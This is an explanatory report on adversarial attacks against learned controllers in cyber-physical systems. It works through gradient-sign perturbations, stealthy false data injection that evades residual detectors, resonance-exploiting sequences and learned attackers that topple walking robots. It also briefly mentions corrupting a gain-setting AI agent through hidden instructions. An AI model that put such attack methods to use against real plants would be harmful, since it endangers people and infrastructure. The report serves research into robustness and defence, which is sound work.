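# Adversarial machine learning against cyber-physical systems: how learned controllers are attacked and what makes them vulnerable

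## Learned components in control systems and the attackers they face

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers measure and control, such as a waterworks, a power grid, a car or a gas plant. Engineers traditionally wrote the control rules by hand, from a mathematical model of the process. Many systems now also contain parts that learn their behaviour from data, for example a neural network that detects lane markings in a camera image, or a control rule that a program found by trial and error in a simulator. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can deliberately cause errors in learned parts, and how to prevent this. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, where a successful attack produces a wrong label. In a cyber-physical system, a wrong output can open a valve or turn a wheel, which changes the process and therefore the next input.

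### One turn of the control loop

Suppose a tank should hold two metres of water while households draw from it. A sensor measures the level. Sensor readings are slightly noisy, so an estimator combines each new reading with earlier ones to estimate the tank's actual level. The controller compares that estimate with the two-metre target and computes a command, which an actuator (here a pump) carries out. The level changes, and the sensor measures it again. Control engineers call the tank the plant and the whole cycle a closed loop. An anomaly detector runs alongside the loop. It predicts the next reading and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. If the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

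Two equations describe the round:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

Here x is the state of the plant (the true water level), u is the command, and y is what the controller receives from the sensor. The function f stands for the physics. The function π is the policy, the rule that maps an observation to an action, and in this short form it includes the estimator. An attacker can add an error at two points:

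y′(t) = y(t) + δ_y(t)

u′(t) = u(t) + δ_u(t)

If the sensor reading y is false, a sound controller responds correctly to the wrong water level. For example, it pumps in more water when the reading is 1.7 metres but the tank holds 2.0. If the command u is false, the controller computes the right command but the pump does something else. The detector also uses y′, so an attacker who controls δ_y controls part of the data used to detect the attack.

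### Where learning enters

Some control systems use a trained network to interpret sensor data. While a float in a tank returns one number, a car's camera returns millions, and nobody can write by hand the function that turns them into "pedestrian, twelve metres ahead". Even if the rest of the controller is conventional, everything it does then depends on that network. A network can also be the control policy itself, taking in sensor readings and outputting commands.

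The learned part can also be a model of the plant. Many controllers choose a command by using f to predict its effect. Where nobody knows f well, such as how a particular building warms and cools, engineers can fit an approximation to past records or fit the controller's own settings. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has built something close to a learned plant model, though it runs outside the live control loop. The World Model that Waymo (2026) announced in February generates camera and lidar (laser ranging) data for simulated drives. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains and tests its driving software in simulation. A fault in the simulator could therefore affect how that software drives on the road.

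The remaining learned component is the anomaly detector, which learns from records what normal operation looks like instead of predicting readings from physical equations. In *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sulfuric acid tank. An attacker slightly alters the inflow or outflow figures that the detector receives, so the detector raises no alarm and the tank can overflow unnoticed. This attack can work even if the controller itself uses no machine learning.

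Policies found by trial and error usually come from reinforcement learning, whose standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts its policy to raise the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗR(s_t). For the tank, the reward could be higher the closer the level is to two metres. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly. Others choose the action with the highest estimated Q-value, which is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. In both cases the learner gathers its own examples,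 so two runs with different random starting points can produce quite different policies for the same task.

### Where learned parts run today

Industry commonly sorts its operational technology, the computers and networks that run equipment, into the levels of the Purdue model. Level 0 touches the physical process and the top levels are the company's ordinary business network. In joint guidance of 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, set out established and potential uses of AI at each level:

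| Level | Equipment | Uses of learned parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process line, including operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
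| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow, and analysis of exported plant data |

Most of these uses are advisory. If an attacker corrupts a maintenance forecast, a person still decides whether to stop the generator. When a learned component sends commands itself, no one reviews them first, and an error reaches the plant within one control cycle. This difference matters more for safety than the software's level in the control hierarchy, so the agencies urge limits on active control without a human in the loop.

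Some plants nonetheless let learned components control the process directly rather than only give advice. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control equipment, reported that several reinforcement learning agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company first trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system so that the older safety functions stayed in place. Yokogawa's own initial figures, from an evaluation that was still running, are 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the washing agent) and around 5 per cent less power. The architecture matters more to this report than the savings, because it puts a learned policy in control of a hazardous process, with conventional protection around it.

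Learned components control vehicles on public roads every day and at scale. Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and the California regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless rides for that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla's robotaxi fleet had passed 10 million autonomous miles by early December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). The version Tesla sells to car owners falls between an advisory system and an autonomous one, because the network drives but the owner is responsible and must stay attentive enough to notice its errors in time.

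The two companies also differ in how they arrange the learned parts. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe an "end-to-end driving network", in which perception and policy are largely one learned function. In an August post, Waymo (2026) calls several types of sensor indispensable after more than 200 million driverless miles. Its vice president of onboard software warns of the risks of relying on a single end-to-end system in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo is a competitor with an interest in that answer, and its argument concerns accidental errors. Neither company's mileage tests whether separate sensors and components also hold up against an attacker who chooses the errors.

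### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within some stated limit, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. A linear model shows why small alterations can be enough. Suppose the model computes g(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of n inputs, and the attacker can change each input by at most ε. The attacker moves the output furthest by changing every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, δ = ε·sign(w), which moves the output by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. If the weights are of similar magnitude m, this is about εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the output by about εm√n. For four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, n is 28,224 and √n is 168, so the chosen changes move the output roughly 168 times as far as random ones.

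A neural network is not linear, but near a given input it often behaves almost as if it were. The attacker therefore replaces w with the gradient of a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right one:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it costs one gradient computation. Its iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps of size η and recomputes the gradient after each:

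δ₀ = 0, δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + η·sign(∇ₓL(x + δₖ)), −ε, ε)

The clip function keeps each component of the total change between −ε and ε. The repeated steps follow the curvature of the loss, which the one-step version ignores, and they usually find a stronger attack but require more computation. To force a particular output, the attacker instead takes steps that reduce the loss measured against that output.

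Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were early in applying the one-step method to policies. They trained networks to play four Atari games with three reinforcement learning algorithms, then altered the images that the trained policies received. A game has no label for the right action, so they assumed that the policy was already good and treated its preferred action as the right one. The loss then measured how far an altered image pulled the policy away from that action. With pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations limited to ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. Scores fell further when the attacker could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. In Pong, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one.

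An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart. ε is so small that when Huang and colleagues converted the attacked images to that format, they were indistinguishable from the originals. An attack that small therefore has to happen inside the computer, after the camera has digitised the picture. The fake ball is closer to something that could exist in the world.

Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that crafted perturbations were an order of magnitude more effective than random noise. The linear argument predicts a difference in this direction, though the ratio Kos found is smaller than 168. This difference explains why a controller that passes every test with noisy sensors may still fail against an attacker.

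### What the attacker wants, knows, reaches and may change

A claim that an attack or defence works means little without a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

In image classification the goal is usually a wrong answer now. In a control loop it is more often a bad state later, and the wrong answer that seems most harmful now may be a poor way of getting there. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, make this exact for a system that switches between states and uses different learned models in each. Their attacker wants to bring the system into a target state as soon as possible. In state s the attacker tries to force an action a† and succeeds with probability α(s, a†); otherwise the system does what it would have done anyway, which is action a with probability P(a|s).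 The attacker thus faces a Markov decision process of their own:

T̃(s, a†, s′) = α(s, a†)·1[a† leads to s′] + (1 − α(s, a†))·Σₐ P(a|s)·1[a leads to s′]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the reward is 1 in the target state and 0 elsewhere, standard methods for solving such processes find the best attack for every state.

Their example is a car with six states, and the attacker wants it to reach "stopped". From lane keeping, the attacker can push the car towards decelerating or towards parking, and either can lead to a stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the push into decelerating works 90 per cent of the time and the push from there to a stop 10 per cent, while the push into parking works 40 per cent of the time and the push from there to a stop 60 per cent. If a failed attempt leaves the car where it was, the first route takes about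 eleven attempts on average (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) and the second about four. The attacker's best move on the motorway therefore depends on how vulnerable the models used during parking are, even though those models are not running at the time. The best route can change again if the car prefers to overtake, because it will drive round a single fake obstacle. The work is preliminary, assumes its probabilities and leaves out failed attempts that trigger some third action, but its point about planning holds despite these simplifications.

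A white-box attacker has the full model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only watch or query it. Choi and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who has the full map of states but little information about the models. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey of evasion because they considered them less realistic in working plants. Control theorists often divide knowledge more finely. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the plant's parameters, its observations and the detection algorithm but not the control policy. Assuming such a strong attacker is sensible when testing a defence but can mislead when judging how likely an attack is.

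An attacker's access determines which part of the loop they can alter. Someone who can reach only the scene can change what the sensor looks at, for example by painting on a road. Interference with the sensor signal, such as false GPS transmissions, corrupts y at its source. An attacker on the network can rewrite y or u in transit, and one at the actuator can change only u. An attacker with access to the training data can alter π before the system runs, by poisoning the data or planting a backdoor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, sort attacks by timing: poisoning happens during training, evasion happens after deployment, and extraction uses repeated queries to reveal how the model works.

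Newer designs give attackers another entry point. *Stable but Unsafe* (2026) considers systems in which an AI agent sets the gain of a conventional controller, which is how strongly the controller's commands respond to a given change in the sensor readings. An attacker can rewrite the gain on its way to the controller or corrupt the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Either attack can work without falsifying the sensor data.

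The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change. For images it is usually the ε above. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) it is a fixed set of compromised sensors, and the attacker must also keep the detector below its threshold. Readings have to be physically possible too, since one above the height of the tank would reveal the attack. Different kinds of budget can't be converted into one another, so the success rate of an attack that can change every pixel of an image is weak evidence of how well an attacker would do with two sensors out of twenty.

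### Intrusion and false data injection

Ordinary intrusion uses a stolen password or a software flaw to make a computer do what its owner never authorised. An adversarial example instead exploits an error in the function that a model has learned. The program runs as written, so an ordinary software patch does not remove the error. Attackers often combine the two methods, since they must get into a network before they can rewrite the readings on it. Wang and colleagues point to old devices with weak security on industrial networks that now connect to office networks. The main exception is an attack through the scene, which changes what a sensor observes and so needs no network access.

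The line between adversarial examples and false data injection is harder to draw, because the latter was a threat to control systems before they contained any learning. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied the conventional estimator with which a control centre works out the state of a grid. In its linear form the meter readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, e is measurement error and the matrix H follows from the layout of the grid. The estimator computes the best-fitting state x̂ and raises an alarm if the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ. Now let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

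‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The injected error cancels. If the honest readings passed the test, the false ones pass as well, however large c is.

When a water tank has two equally trusted level sensors, the estimated level is the average of their readings. If one sensor reads half a metre too high, the estimate is a quarter of a metre too high, and a detector can notice that the sensors disagree. If both read half a metre too high, the estimate is wrong by the full half metre, but the sensors agree as well as before, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

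Liu and colleagues tested the attack in simulation on standard models of power grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, compromising ten was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. They acknowledged that the attacker has to know H, which is not easy to obtain, and has to alter the right meters. Their analysis also relies on a linear approximation of the grid.

False data injection means replacing measurements, and the replacement is also an adversarial example if the attacker chooses it to fool a learned model. The linear estimator has an exact blind spot that anyone who knows H can write down. No short formula gives the blind spots of a learned model, so the attacker has to search for them with gradients or queries, and a replacement that works on one reading may fail on the next. Since 2009, attackers have also begun to use learning. *Model-Free Generative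 Stealthy Attacks* describes an attacker who needs neither a model of the plant nor the detector's settings and learns everything from recordings of normal operation. Liu and colleagues counted the need to know H as a serious obstacle, but this attacker can get around it by collecting enough data.

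## How a feedback loop enlarges a small false reading

In a control loop, the effect of a false reading persists in the plant. If the reading makes the pump run slightly too long, the tank is slightly too full at the next measurement, and the controller has to correct that real error using readings that may also be false. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding as a recurring theme in work on learned policies that distinguishes them from models trained on labelled examples. Some loops damp errors instead, and a single loop can damp one sequence of false readings but amplify another of equal size.

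### One plant, two controllers

Let x be a plant's deviation from its target, and suppose that it grows by 10 per cent per step if nobody intervenes, much as a leaning pole leans further. The controller reads the deviation with an error w, which the attacker chooses, and pushes back in proportion to the reading:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t)

u(t) = −k(x(t) + w(t)), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1

The number k is the controller's gain. Putting the second line into the first gives

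x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)·x(t) − k·w(t)

Each step therefore multiplies the old deviation by 1.1 − k and adds a new error of at most 0.1k. Without an attacker, the deviation shrinks toward zero whenever 1.1 − k is between −1 and 1, so any k between 0.1 and 2.1 keeps the plant stable.

Take k = 0.6, which makes the multiplier 0.5. An attacker who always reports a value 0.1 too low adds 0.06 per step. Half of each addition survives to the next step and a quarter to the one after, so the deviation approaches

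0.06 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.12

No other sequence can do more harm, because every term already has its full size and the same sign.

With k = 1.9 the controller over-corrects. The multiplier is −0.8, so a deviation of 1 becomes −0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards zero. A constant false reading now adds 0.19 per step, but the surviving parts of earlier errors alternate in sign and largely cancel:

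0.19 × (1 − 0.8 + 0.64 − …) = 0.19/1.8 ≈ 0.11

The deviation peaks at 0.19 after the first step and then settles to that value. Suppose instead that the attacker reverses the sign of the false reading at every step. Each new error then pushes the plant in the direction in which it is already swinging, and the terms add up:

0.19 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.19/0.2 = 0.95

The first five deviations are 0.19, −0.34, 0.46, −0.56 and 0.64. The table gives the size of the deviation each pattern eventually produces, with k = 1.1 added for comparison.

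| Gain k | Multiplier 1.1 − k | Constant false reading | Alternating false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.9 | −0.8 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

An engineer who tested only for a badly calibrated sensor, which reads too high or too low by a fixed amount, would rate k = 1.9 slightly better than k = 0.6, but k = 1.9 is about eight times worse against an attacker. The budget is the same in every cell of the table, so the difference comes entirely from timing.

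### The worst-case gain

The same calculation works for any loop that responds linearly, however many steps an error takes to fade. Falsify a single reading by one unit, leave all later readings alone, and record the deviation at each step that follows. This record is the loop's impulse response, h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on. In the example it is h(i) = −k(1.1 − k)ⁱ. Because the loop is linear, the effect of a whole sequence of false readings is the sum of the effects of each one, starting here from zero deviation:

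x(T) = h(0)·w(T−1) + h(1)·w(T−2) + … + h(T−1)·w(0)

An attacker who may alter every reading by up to ε makes this sum as large as possible by giving each false reading the sign of the response that it will meet:

w(T−1−i) = ε·sign(h(i))

Every term is then positive, and the deviation approaches ε·Σ|h(i)| as the attack continues. Control theorists call Σ|h(i)| the L1 norm of the loop. This is the worst-case gain, or the largest deviation an attacker can cause per unit of budget. It equals 1.2 for k = 0.6 and 9.5 for k = 1.9.

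This is the calculation behind the fast gradient sign method, with time steps in place of pixels. An attacker who knows the impulse response can also compute the whole sequence in advance, because the formula doesn't depend on the plant's current state.

Random errors rarely combine this way. If the false readings are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the deviation at k = 1.9 has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The probability that it exceeds 0.85 at a given step is below one in a billion, because a long run of recent errors would all need the right sign and nearly the full size. The more slowly errors fade in a loop, the longer that run must be.

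### The small-gain condition

The sum above does not apply directly to a neural network, because the network's output is not strictly proportional to its input. Since the 1960s, control engineers have used a cruder test for such cases, which checks whether an error always shrinks on each pass around the loop. If it does, the errors from successive passes add up to a finite total.

In symbols, suppose that the controller's output is never more than γ times its input, and that the plant's worst-case gain from command to reading is g. The loop is safe in this sense if

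γ·g < 1

The bound on the readings follows in two lines. Write Y for the largest reading and D for the largest effect that the attacker's errors would have on the readings if the controller did not respond to them. The controller's response can add at most γgY, so

Y ≤ γgY + D, and therefore Y ≤ D/(1 − γg)

The loop can at most double the direct effect when γg is 0.5, and can multiply that effect by ten when γg is 0.9.

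A plant that diverges when left alone has no finite g. The usual remedy is to split the controller into two parts, a linear one that stabilises the plant and a remainder, and apply the condition to the remainder. In the example, let the linear part have gain k and let a neural network supply the rest. The stabilised plant has g = 1/(1 − |1.1 − k|), which is 2 for k = 0.6 and 5 for k = 1.9. The condition therefore allows the network a gain of up to 0.5 when k = 0.6, but only 0.2 when k = 1.9. These limits equal the distance from each k to the nearer end of the stable range, 0.1 to 2.1.

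A loop that fails the condition may still be stable, because the test accounts only for the size of the errors, not for the chance that they cancel. For linear systems, the condition is exact if nothing is known about one component except its gain. *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (2024) explains that whenever the condition fails, some component within the permitted gain would destabilise the loop.

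Researchers still build on this test for learned controllers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) includes a version that bounds how far apart two runs of the same loop can drift under different disturbances. The inequality to be solved does not grow as the network gets deeper. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller jointly with a proof of its gain bound.

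### A neural network balancing a pole

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) applied the sign-matching idea to a learned policy that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They trained a small network, with 16 units in each hidden layer, by reinforcement learning over two million steps. Many policies that scored perfectly on the standard reward in training became unstable in longer simulations, so the researchers rewarded the policy for keeping both the deviations and the control effort small.

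The attacker could falsify only one signal, the measured angle of the pole. To design the false readings, the team replaced the network with a linear approximation and combined it with the equations of the cart and pole. From this they computed the impulse response, which describes how a false angle now affects the true angle later. They gave each false reading the largest permitted size and the sign of the matching term in the impulse response, for 2,500 steps of 0.02 seconds each. Because the calculation relies on a linear approximation of the network, it may not find the worst possible sequence.

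A comparison run used random false readings under the same budget for a million steps, or about five and a half hours of balancing. The paper measures angles in units of 0.014 degrees, the largest false reading for which the small-gain condition could guarantee anything about this network.

| Quantity | Paper's units | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Largest false reading allowed | 5 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation of the pole's angle under random readings | 1.1 | 0.015 |
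| Largest deviation in a million random steps | 5.2 | 0.073 |
| Largest deviation under the designed sequence | 31.4 | 0.44 |

The designed sequence lasted 50 seconds and moved the pole six times as far as it ever moved in the random test. Its result was about 29 standard deviations from the mean of the random runs. An engineer who looked only at the million random steps might have concluded that deviations above 5.2 were practically impossible. Wang, Weng and Daniel attribute the difference to resonance. They say their sequence excites an oscillation to which the loop is prone, while random readings usually don't.

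None of these angles would topple a pole. In a similar simulated task, described below, the pole counts as fallen only beyond 15 degrees. The result matters because the designed sequence turned a false reading of 0.07 degrees into a real deviation 6.3 times as large. If that ratio held for larger attacks, a false reading of about 2.4 degrees would tilt the pole to 15 degrees. The experiment did not test larger attacks, though, and a network's response can change considerably over that range. The result also comes from a simulation with linearised physics, a single small network and an attacker who knew both the network and the plant.

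The method does not rely on any property specific to neural networks. The team found the damaging sequence from a linear approximation of the policy, so a hand-written linear controller with the same coefficients would have the same resonance. A human designer can also produce such a controller, though training may do so without anyone noticing.

### Limits that hold for every controller

Better tuning would remove most, but not all, of the problem at k = 1.9. Suppose the plant in the scalar example is at +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker makes both cases read zero. The controller cannot tell them apart, so it must issue the same command u in both. One step later the deviation is 0.11 + u or −0.11 + u, and no u makes both smaller than 0.11 in magnitude. This holds for a neural network of any size, a controller that uses all past readings, and a human operator. The simple controller with k =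 1.1 already achieves this limit, so 0.11 of the 0.95 deviation at k = 1.9 is due to the plant and the rest is due to the choice of gain.

Real plants have similar limits, and some are much stricter. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain them with an experiment that needs only an extensible pointer balanced by hand. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, turned the idea into a test of learned controllers. A simulated camera watched a pole on a cart while the researchers hid a growing part of the pole from the top down. Theory gives a minimum for the gain from sensor error to the position under control, whatever the controller:

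gain ≥ |(pq − 1)/(p − q)|

Here p describes how quickly the pole falls and q depends on the height of the highest visible point. As that point moves down, q approaches p and the minimum rises. With the dimensions used in the simulation, the minimum is about 2.1 when the camera sees 90 per cent of the pole and 3.9 when it sees 70 per cent. The gain in this formula compares the energy of the two signals over time, whereas the L1 norm compares their peaks.

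The team tried both policies trained by reinforcement learning and conventional robust controllers designed from a model fitted to data. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 500, that each type of controller kept the pole up when working from colour images.

| Visible part of the pole | Reinforcement learning | Conventional robust control |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 420 | 361 |
| 90% | 252 | 229 |
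| 80% | 125 | 24 |
| 70% | 81 | 6 |

Both deteriorated as the theory predicts, and the learned policies lasted longer on average in every row. The errors were ordinary mistakes, typically 0.25 per cent of the range, made by a network estimating position from images. The same minimum gain applies to errors that an attacker chooses in order to do harm.

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) gives conditions under which no control policy can keep a linear plant within its permitted range when an attacker alters its commands, even if the controller knows the plant's exact state at every step. For plants that diverge when left alone, how large the attack must be depends mainly on how fast they diverge. In the paper's one-variable example, deviations grow by 10% per step and the controller's strongest command is 1. An attacker who can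 add more than 1/1.1, or about 0.91, to each command will eventually drive the plant out of any range. The first push leaves a deviation of at least 0.91, which grows within one step to more than 1, so the controller can't fully cancel it, and the attacker then pushes again in the same direction. Trodden and colleagues point out that detecting such an attack doesn't help the operator, because no available command is strong enough to counter it.

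### What tests without timing miss

Feedback also protects against many false readings. Sound at the right pitch can make a drone's gyroscope register a vibration that isn't there. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor weaknesses, reports that flight controllers are immune to most such oscillating errors above about 5 hertz. The alternating sequence in the scalar example behaves similarly at k = 0.6, where it moves the plant by only 0.04. An attacker therefore has to find a frequency that the particular loop responds to, and the system will look robust to a defender who tests at the wrong one. In many linear loops, designers can't reduce the effect of disturbances at some frequencies without increasing it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

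Timing matters even when the attacker falsifies nothing. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained an attacker to choose when to jam the signals of a simulated drone. The learned schedule needed 0.65 seconds of jamming per failure, compared with 0.92 for regular bursts and 1.83 for a greedy rule, which picks whatever looks best at the moment. Its largest advantage over these simple schedules came against a conventional linear controller, which again suggests that the weakness does not depend on the controller being learned. Against some controllers that choose their own sampling times, however, regular bursts did better than the learned schedule because their rhythm happened to match the sampling.

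*STA* (2026), a study of attacks on driving policies, reports that existing methods mostly alter each observation separately and largely ignore how errors build up over time. These attacks are a harder test than random noise, as *BadWAM* (2026) confirmed for models that predict future images along with their actions. But they may still resemble the constant false reading at k = 1.9, which is the most harmful choice for the next step but does almost no harm over the following twenty. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searched for whole sequences of disturbances instead. It found small disturbances that made state-of-the-art walking controllers for four-legged robots fail, although those controllers had coped well with sensor noise and external pushes.

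## What a learned controller adds to the weaknesses of a conventional one

Hand-written controllers can also resonate, and a fast-diverging plant limits them too. Learning may add to these weaknesses in six ways. A network's gain varies from state to state in ways no designer chose. It has no stated stability margin, and nobody has defined its behaviour outside the training data. It often takes thousands of inputs, an attacker can follow its gradients, and it depends on data, suppliers and network connections that a simpler controller can do without. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and conventional controllers share some of them.

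### Gains that no designer chose

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard conventional design that keeps a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands as small as possible. With the target at zero, its rule is

u = −Kx

The gain matrix K is the same in every state, so an engineer can tell from it how strongly the controller will react to a false reading. A neural network's gain is the slope of its output, which varies from state to state. Ordinary training does not control that slope. If a network learns by imitating correct commands, for example, training penalises the difference between its command and the correct one, which can be small even where the slope is steep.

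Take again the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), and suppose that a network should have learned u = −0.6x but has learned

u = −0.6x + 0.01·sin(200x)

The learned controller's command is never wrong by more than 0.01. But the slope of the added ripple is 2·cos(200x), so the gain k ranges from −1.4 to 2.6, while the plant is stable only for gains between 0.1 and 2.1. Close to the target, each step multiplies the deviation by 2.5, so the plant cannot settle there. The damage stays small because the ripple adds at most 0.01 per step and half of each addition carries over to the next, which keeps the lasting deviation below 0.02. The benefit to an attacker is similarly limited. Where the slope is steepest, a tiny false reading causes about four times the intended response, but the ripple hardly affects the response to a large one.

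A stability margin is how far the gain can drift before the loop becomes unstable. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) uses the classical result that, near the target, a loop with a continuous-time LQR controller stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor above one half. A trained network does not come with such a margin. After training, engineers can compute the network's slope at the target and check that small deviations shrink, but this check covers only states near the target.

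### Accurate networks that fail to stabilise the plant

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts the right commands also controls the plant. Their plant was a simulated process that diverges without control, based on an equation from fluid dynamics, with 64 state variables and two control inputs. They computed the optimal commands from many random starting states and trained networks to reproduce them. The training sets held between 8 and 128 trajectories, and they repeated the training ten times for each size. They measured accuracy on 400 new trajectories, or 66,060 points. Then they let each network control the process in 100 simulations that started at the edge of the training range, and counted it as reliable only if it succeeded in all 100.

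Ordinary networks needed high accuracy to stabilise the process even close to its target, and some very accurate ones still failed when it started further away. In one simulation, the plant followed the optimal trajectory closely for about 15 time units and then diverged.

Test accuracy misses such failures partly because the test points come from trajectories under optimal control. Once the network is in charge, its own small errors carry the plant into other states, where its commands may be worse. An average also hides the worst point. The paper proves that if the largest error δ anywhere in a region stays below a certain threshold, a plant that starts close enough to the target ends up within a distance proportional to δ. But a test reveals only δ_N, the largest error among N sampled points. If the points are independent, the probability that the true maximum exceeds δ_N by more than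 ε is

Pr(δ > δ_N + ε) = Fᴺ

where F is the probability that the error at a random point lies more than ε below the maximum. Suppose that the states with near-maximal errors fill a millionth of the region. A test with 66,060 independent points then misses them about 94 per cent of the time. A pocket that spans a tenth of the range in each direction fills a millionth of a six-variable region, but only 10⁻⁶⁴ of a region with 64 variables. An attacker does not have to sample at random and can search for the pocket, then steer the plant towards it.

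The team also built controllers that add a network's output to the LQR command and subtract the network's output at the target. Every one of these controllers stabilised the process in every simulation, even when it was trained on little data and was inaccurate. Another way of combining a network with LQR was also stable near the target in practice, but did no better than an ordinary network over the wider range. A margin at the target therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. None of these tests included an attacker.

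### Walking robots outside their training conditions

A linear controller applies the same formula in every state, although it may fail to stabilise a nonlinear plant far from the target. With a neural network, even the form of the response to unfamiliar inputs is an unplanned by-product of training. Engineers usually address this with domain randomisation, which varies the forces, sensor noise and physical properties in the simulator so that training covers more conditions. Shi and colleagues examined how far this protects ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

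The attacker was another policy trained by reinforcement learning. It observed the same data as the walking controller and lost reward for every time step in which the robot stayed up. It also earned smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the motors, which guided the search before it had caused any falls. When the team instead rewarded the attacker for lowering the walking controller's reward, the attack did not make the robot fall. The team also discouraged abrupt changes in the attack, because real sensor errors do not jump between extremes.

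The simpler of two walking controllers received no information about the terrain. The attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes under the same limit caused no falls in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned attacker toppled the robot every time. Researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled pushes and some steering commands. Three succeeded, and the fastest of them took four seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for a learned attacker under similar restrictions.

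The other controller had helped to win a contest for robots in tunnels and caves run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Here the attacker could alter three things, each by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds:

| What the attacker could alter | Limit |
|---|---|
| Steering commands | 0.5 metres per second along each horizontal axis; 0.5 radians per second in turning |
| The robot's estimate of its orientation | 3 degrees on each axis |
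| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons |

No single type of alteration was enough, but any two together made the simulated robot fall. The team repeated the attack on steering and orientation with a real robot on flat ground. The robot lost its balance when the orientation error could reach 3 degrees but not when the limit was 2, as in the simulation. Its ordinary orientation error on a flat indoor floor peaks at almost 3 degrees, so the attack worked by coordinating errors of roughly normal size.

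Shi and colleagues trained a robot's controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. The robot withstood stronger pushes than one whose controller had no such training, but a learned attacker with the same 100-newton limit still toppled it. Random training was not enough because independent random draws rarely produce the sequence of pushes needed to make the robot fall.

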